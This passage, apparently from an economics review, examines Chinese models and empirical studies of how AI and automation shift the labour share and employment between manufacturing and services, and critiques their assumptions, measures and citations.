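|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | from 77.5% to 59.6% | −19.0 | +1.1 |
| 2012–2020 | from 59.6% to 66.0% | +2.2 | +4.2 |

About a third of the recovery thus came from within industries. The labour share in manufacturing kept falling, so this gain must have come from services.

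AI probably had little to do with the large fall in the labour share before 2012. In the model, automation means any replacement of workers by capital, and Pan, Gai and Hu date the rapid growth of industrial robots in China from 2011. The labour share is also a model result, which Lu, Cui and Wang compute from output shares, wages and employment, assuming a 15% return on capital. A published estimate they use for comparison is also U-shaped, but its low point is in 2007.

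They disagree with Guo most over the elasticity of substitution between the two industries' products. They set it at 3, and at 2 as a check, whereas Guo and his co-authors use values between 0.147 and 0.25 for broad sectors. More capital shifts spending towards manufactures with a value of 3, but towards services with Guo's values.

If capital grows by 5% a year until 2050 and nothing else changes, the labour share in Lu, Cui and Wang's model falls from 66% to 41.2%. The shift towards manufacturing accounts for 11.2 percentage points of that fall. With an elasticity below 1, the economy would shift away from manufacturing instead, and the labour share would fall less. Lu, Cui and Wang report that values below 1 don't reproduce the recovery after 2012, but they chose their value of 3 without estimating it, so Guo's estimate for China is better supported.

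### Routine, cognitive and social skills

Pan Shan, who had written with Guo in 2024, worked with Gai and Hu on the other half of Guo's question, how AI affects jobs. They cite the 2019 paper for its view of AI as a general technology. Their model divides labour in manufacturing and services into routine, cognitive and social skills. To measure these, they sorted the key words in China's official descriptions of occupations and applied the results to census data. In 2010, routine skills made up 78.7% of manufacturing employment and 40.2% of service employment.

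In their baseline, Pan, Gai and Hu assume that a 10% improvement in AI raises the productivity of routine skills by about 8%, cognitive skills by 4% and social skills by 2%. They chose these effects to represent robots and other early AI. They calibrated the elasticity of substitution at 0.6 between the two industries' products, 0.8 between skills in manufacturing and 0.78 between skills in services. All three are below 1, so employment moves away from the skills and the industry that gain most in productivity.

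They then ran the model for 30 one-year periods, starting in 2010. In two further runs, AI gradually gets better at cognitive work, and to a lesser extent at social work. The changes are in percentage points of employment.

| Share of employment | Baseline | AI improves at cognitive work | AI improves faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine skills | −23.4 | −20.8 | −16.4 |
| Cognitive skills | +4.9 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
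| Social skills | +18.5 | +21.4 | +18.2 |
| Manufacturing | −15.4 | −14.2 | −11.4 |

When AI improves at cognitive work, the cognitive share first rises and then falls. Manufacturing loses fewer jobs because productivity gains in the two industries become more similar. In 2024, Pan and Guo had described a similar slowing for jobs within manufacturing.

Movement between industries accounts for about a quarter of the baseline fall in routine work. More than half comes from changes within services, so a study limited to factories would miss most of the effect.

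The directions of the model's results are more reliable than their sizes. Only AI grows in the baseline, and Pan, Gai and Hu chose the elasticity of 0.6 to match manufacturing's share of employment from 2010 to 2023. In the model, AI therefore causes the whole decline in that share, including any part that came from rising incomes or trade. AI also improves by 30% a year, a rate taken from the growth of Chinese AI patent applications. At that rate, routine skills are about 440 times as productive in the last period as at the start.

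The labour share can't change in the model, because labour is its only input and workers receive all the income. Yin Yanhui, Miao Yan and Sun Xiangdong (2024) include the labour share in their general equilibrium model in *智能技术渗透、劳动力市场变革与技术红利释放* (Intelligent Technology, Labour Market Change and the Technology Dividend). As AI spreads in their model, wages rise but the labour share keeps falling, and workers gain less than the owners of capital do.

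### Citations of the 2019 paper

Li Jing, Yan Yueqi and Pan Liqun (2023) cite Guo's 2019 paper for a much more definite claim, that AI lowers the labour share in the economy as a whole. They make this claim in the introduction to *人工智能、劳动力任务类型与城市规模工资溢价* (AI, Types of Work and the Urban Wage Premium), where they also cite a 2018 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo in support.

That is too simple for either paper. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, as Li and Wang explain, the labour share depends on the range of tasks left to workers. Automation narrows that range and new tasks widen it, so the share can move either way. The Chinese title of Guo's paper refers to changes (变动) in the labour share without giving a direction. The citation also leaves out the conditions that determine the direction in models like his.

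The error barely affects the study by Li, Yan and Pan, which is about wages. Using a 2018 survey of Chinese workers and data on industrial robots, they find that AI increases the extra pay that non-routine workers earn in larger cities. But a reader who knew Guo's paper only through this citation would think that AI always lowers the labour share.

### Evidence from firms

Studies of Chinese firms disagree about how AI affects labour's share of income. In *人工智能提升企业劳动收入份额了吗* (Has AI Raised Firms' Labour Share?), Jin Chenfei and colleagues (2020) found that firms applying AI raised their labour share by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points on average. They matched these firms with similar ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. The gain was largest in labour-intensive firms, larger in private firms than in others, and smaller in exporters. They submitted the study in March 2019, before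 Guo's paper appeared that July, so they weren't testing his argument.

In *人工智能发展对企业劳动收入份额的影响* (The Impact of AI Development on Firms' Labour Share), Zeng Jianghong and Zhao Dan (2025) also found a rise in the labour share. They used data on listed non-financial companies from 2016 to 2022 and treated the creation of China's national AI pilot zones as a natural experiment. Ordinary employees received most of the gain, and higher minimum wages strengthened the effect. The zones worked partly by making it easier for firms to raise money and by encouraging them to innovate. The result therefore reflects a package of local policies, and some of the gain might have occurred even if no firm used more AI.

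He Xiaogang and Mao Xinya (2025) found the opposite in *人工智能、企业市场势力与劳动收入份额* (AI, Market Power and the Labour Share). They used BERT, a language model trained on hand-labelled patents, to identify listed companies' AI patents from 2012 to 2022. They then compared each company with itself over time, allowing for changes common to its industry in each year. By their main estimate, going from zero to nine AI patent applications in a year lowers a company's labour share by about 0.55 percentage points, from an average of 14.6%.

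The average is so low because He and Mao divide pay by revenue instead of value added. Suppose a firm sells goods for 100, buys materials for 60 and pays 20 in wages. Wages are then 20% of revenue and 50% of value added. If sales rise to 120 and materials to 80 while wages stay at 20, the share of revenue drops to about 17%, but the share of value added is still 50%. Some of the measured fall could therefore come from firms buying more from suppliers.

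He and Mao attribute the fall to market power. They argue that AI cuts costs and makes products more distinctive, which lets firms charge a higher markup over cost, and that the extra profit reduces workers' share. But controlling for the markup shrinks the estimated effect of AI only from −0.0024 to −0.0020, so markups account for about a sixth of it. The link from AI to markups is also only weakly significant.

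They also reject capital deepening, the channel closest to Guo's work, on questionable grounds. In their data, AI is associated with more capital per worker, which is associated with a lower labour share. Once they control for capital, AI has no significant effect on the labour share. They conclude that the channel doesn't operate, but the same pattern would appear if AI affected the labour share mainly through capital deepening. The test uses about half the sample, so it can't settle the question.

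The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Li and Wang point out that patents record who invents AI, but many firms buy it as a service. A company with many AI patents may be a highly profitable technology supplier, while a company in a pilot zone may use AI every day without having any patents.

### Movement between industries

Even if the firm studies agreed, they could not confirm or refute a claim about the national labour share, which also changes when industries grow at different rates or when firms with a low labour share take business from others. The study by He and Mao compares firms within the same industry and year, so its estimate excludes AI's effects on the industry as a whole. If AI makes all factory goods cheaper and spending moves to services, the estimate does not include the resulting change in the national labour share.

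Comparing firms inside and outside the pilot zones has a similar limit, because prices and wages can also change outside the zones. In *人工智能如何驱动劳动力再配置？* (How Does AI Drive Labour Reallocation?), Chen Ying, Chen Ziqi and Gong Xiyan (2025) used a national household survey from 2016 to 2022 to look for workers moving between industries. They found that the zones moved workers from services to manufacturing, with stronger effects among younger workers and those with better digital skills. Pan, Gai and Hu's model predicts the reverse for AI that mainly improves routine work.

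The two reported effects of pilot zones could offset each other. In the earlier example, manufacturing and services are equally large, with labour shares of 40% and 60%. If the zones raised both shares by one point and also moved 5% of total value added from services to manufacturing, the national labour share would be 0.55 × 41% + 0.45 × 61%, or 50%, the same as before, even if the labour share had risen in every firm.

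City data capture some of this movement. In *人工智能与劳动收入份额* (AI and the Labour Share), Hui Wei (2022) used data on 287 Chinese cities from 2005 to 2018 and found that AI raised the labour share in the short run by raising wages, but that in the long run productivity caught up with wages and the effect was no longer significant. A city is not a closed economy, since its factories sell to the rest of the country, but city data address Guo's question more closely than a comparison of firms does.

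In their August 2026 survey, Li and Wang conclude that AI has no single effect on the labour share. They note that models of AI and income distribution usually focus on production and seldom deal directly with changes in what people buy. As incomes rise, spending on health care, education and other labour-intensive services may grow, offsetting some of the job losses from automation in manufacturing. Guo studies this kind of shift, although Li and Wang don't discuss his papers. In one of the new Chinese models they describe, by Sun Haoning and colleagues, the labour share falls if AI replaces workers across a wide range of tasks.

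The data also predate most AI adoption by Chinese firms. The samples of He and Mao and of Zeng and Zhao end in 2022. Li and Wang report that about 20% of Chinese firms used AI according to the 2024 economic census, and that about a quarter of listed companies had adopted generative AI by the end of 2025.

A fair test of Guo's argument would use accounts for whole industries, including services and unlisted firms. It would need each industry's labour share of value added, size, prices and actual AI use in each year. An economist could then separate changes within industries from movement between them, as Lu, Cui and Wang do, but with measured labour shares. The most informative step would be to measure how an industry's share of spending changes when AI makes its products cheaper. That share should fall under Guo's elasticities and rise under those of Lu, Cui and Wang. The test would also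 need differences in AI use that were not caused by the industries' own success, because productive firms tend to adopt AI first and their labour shares might have changed anyway.
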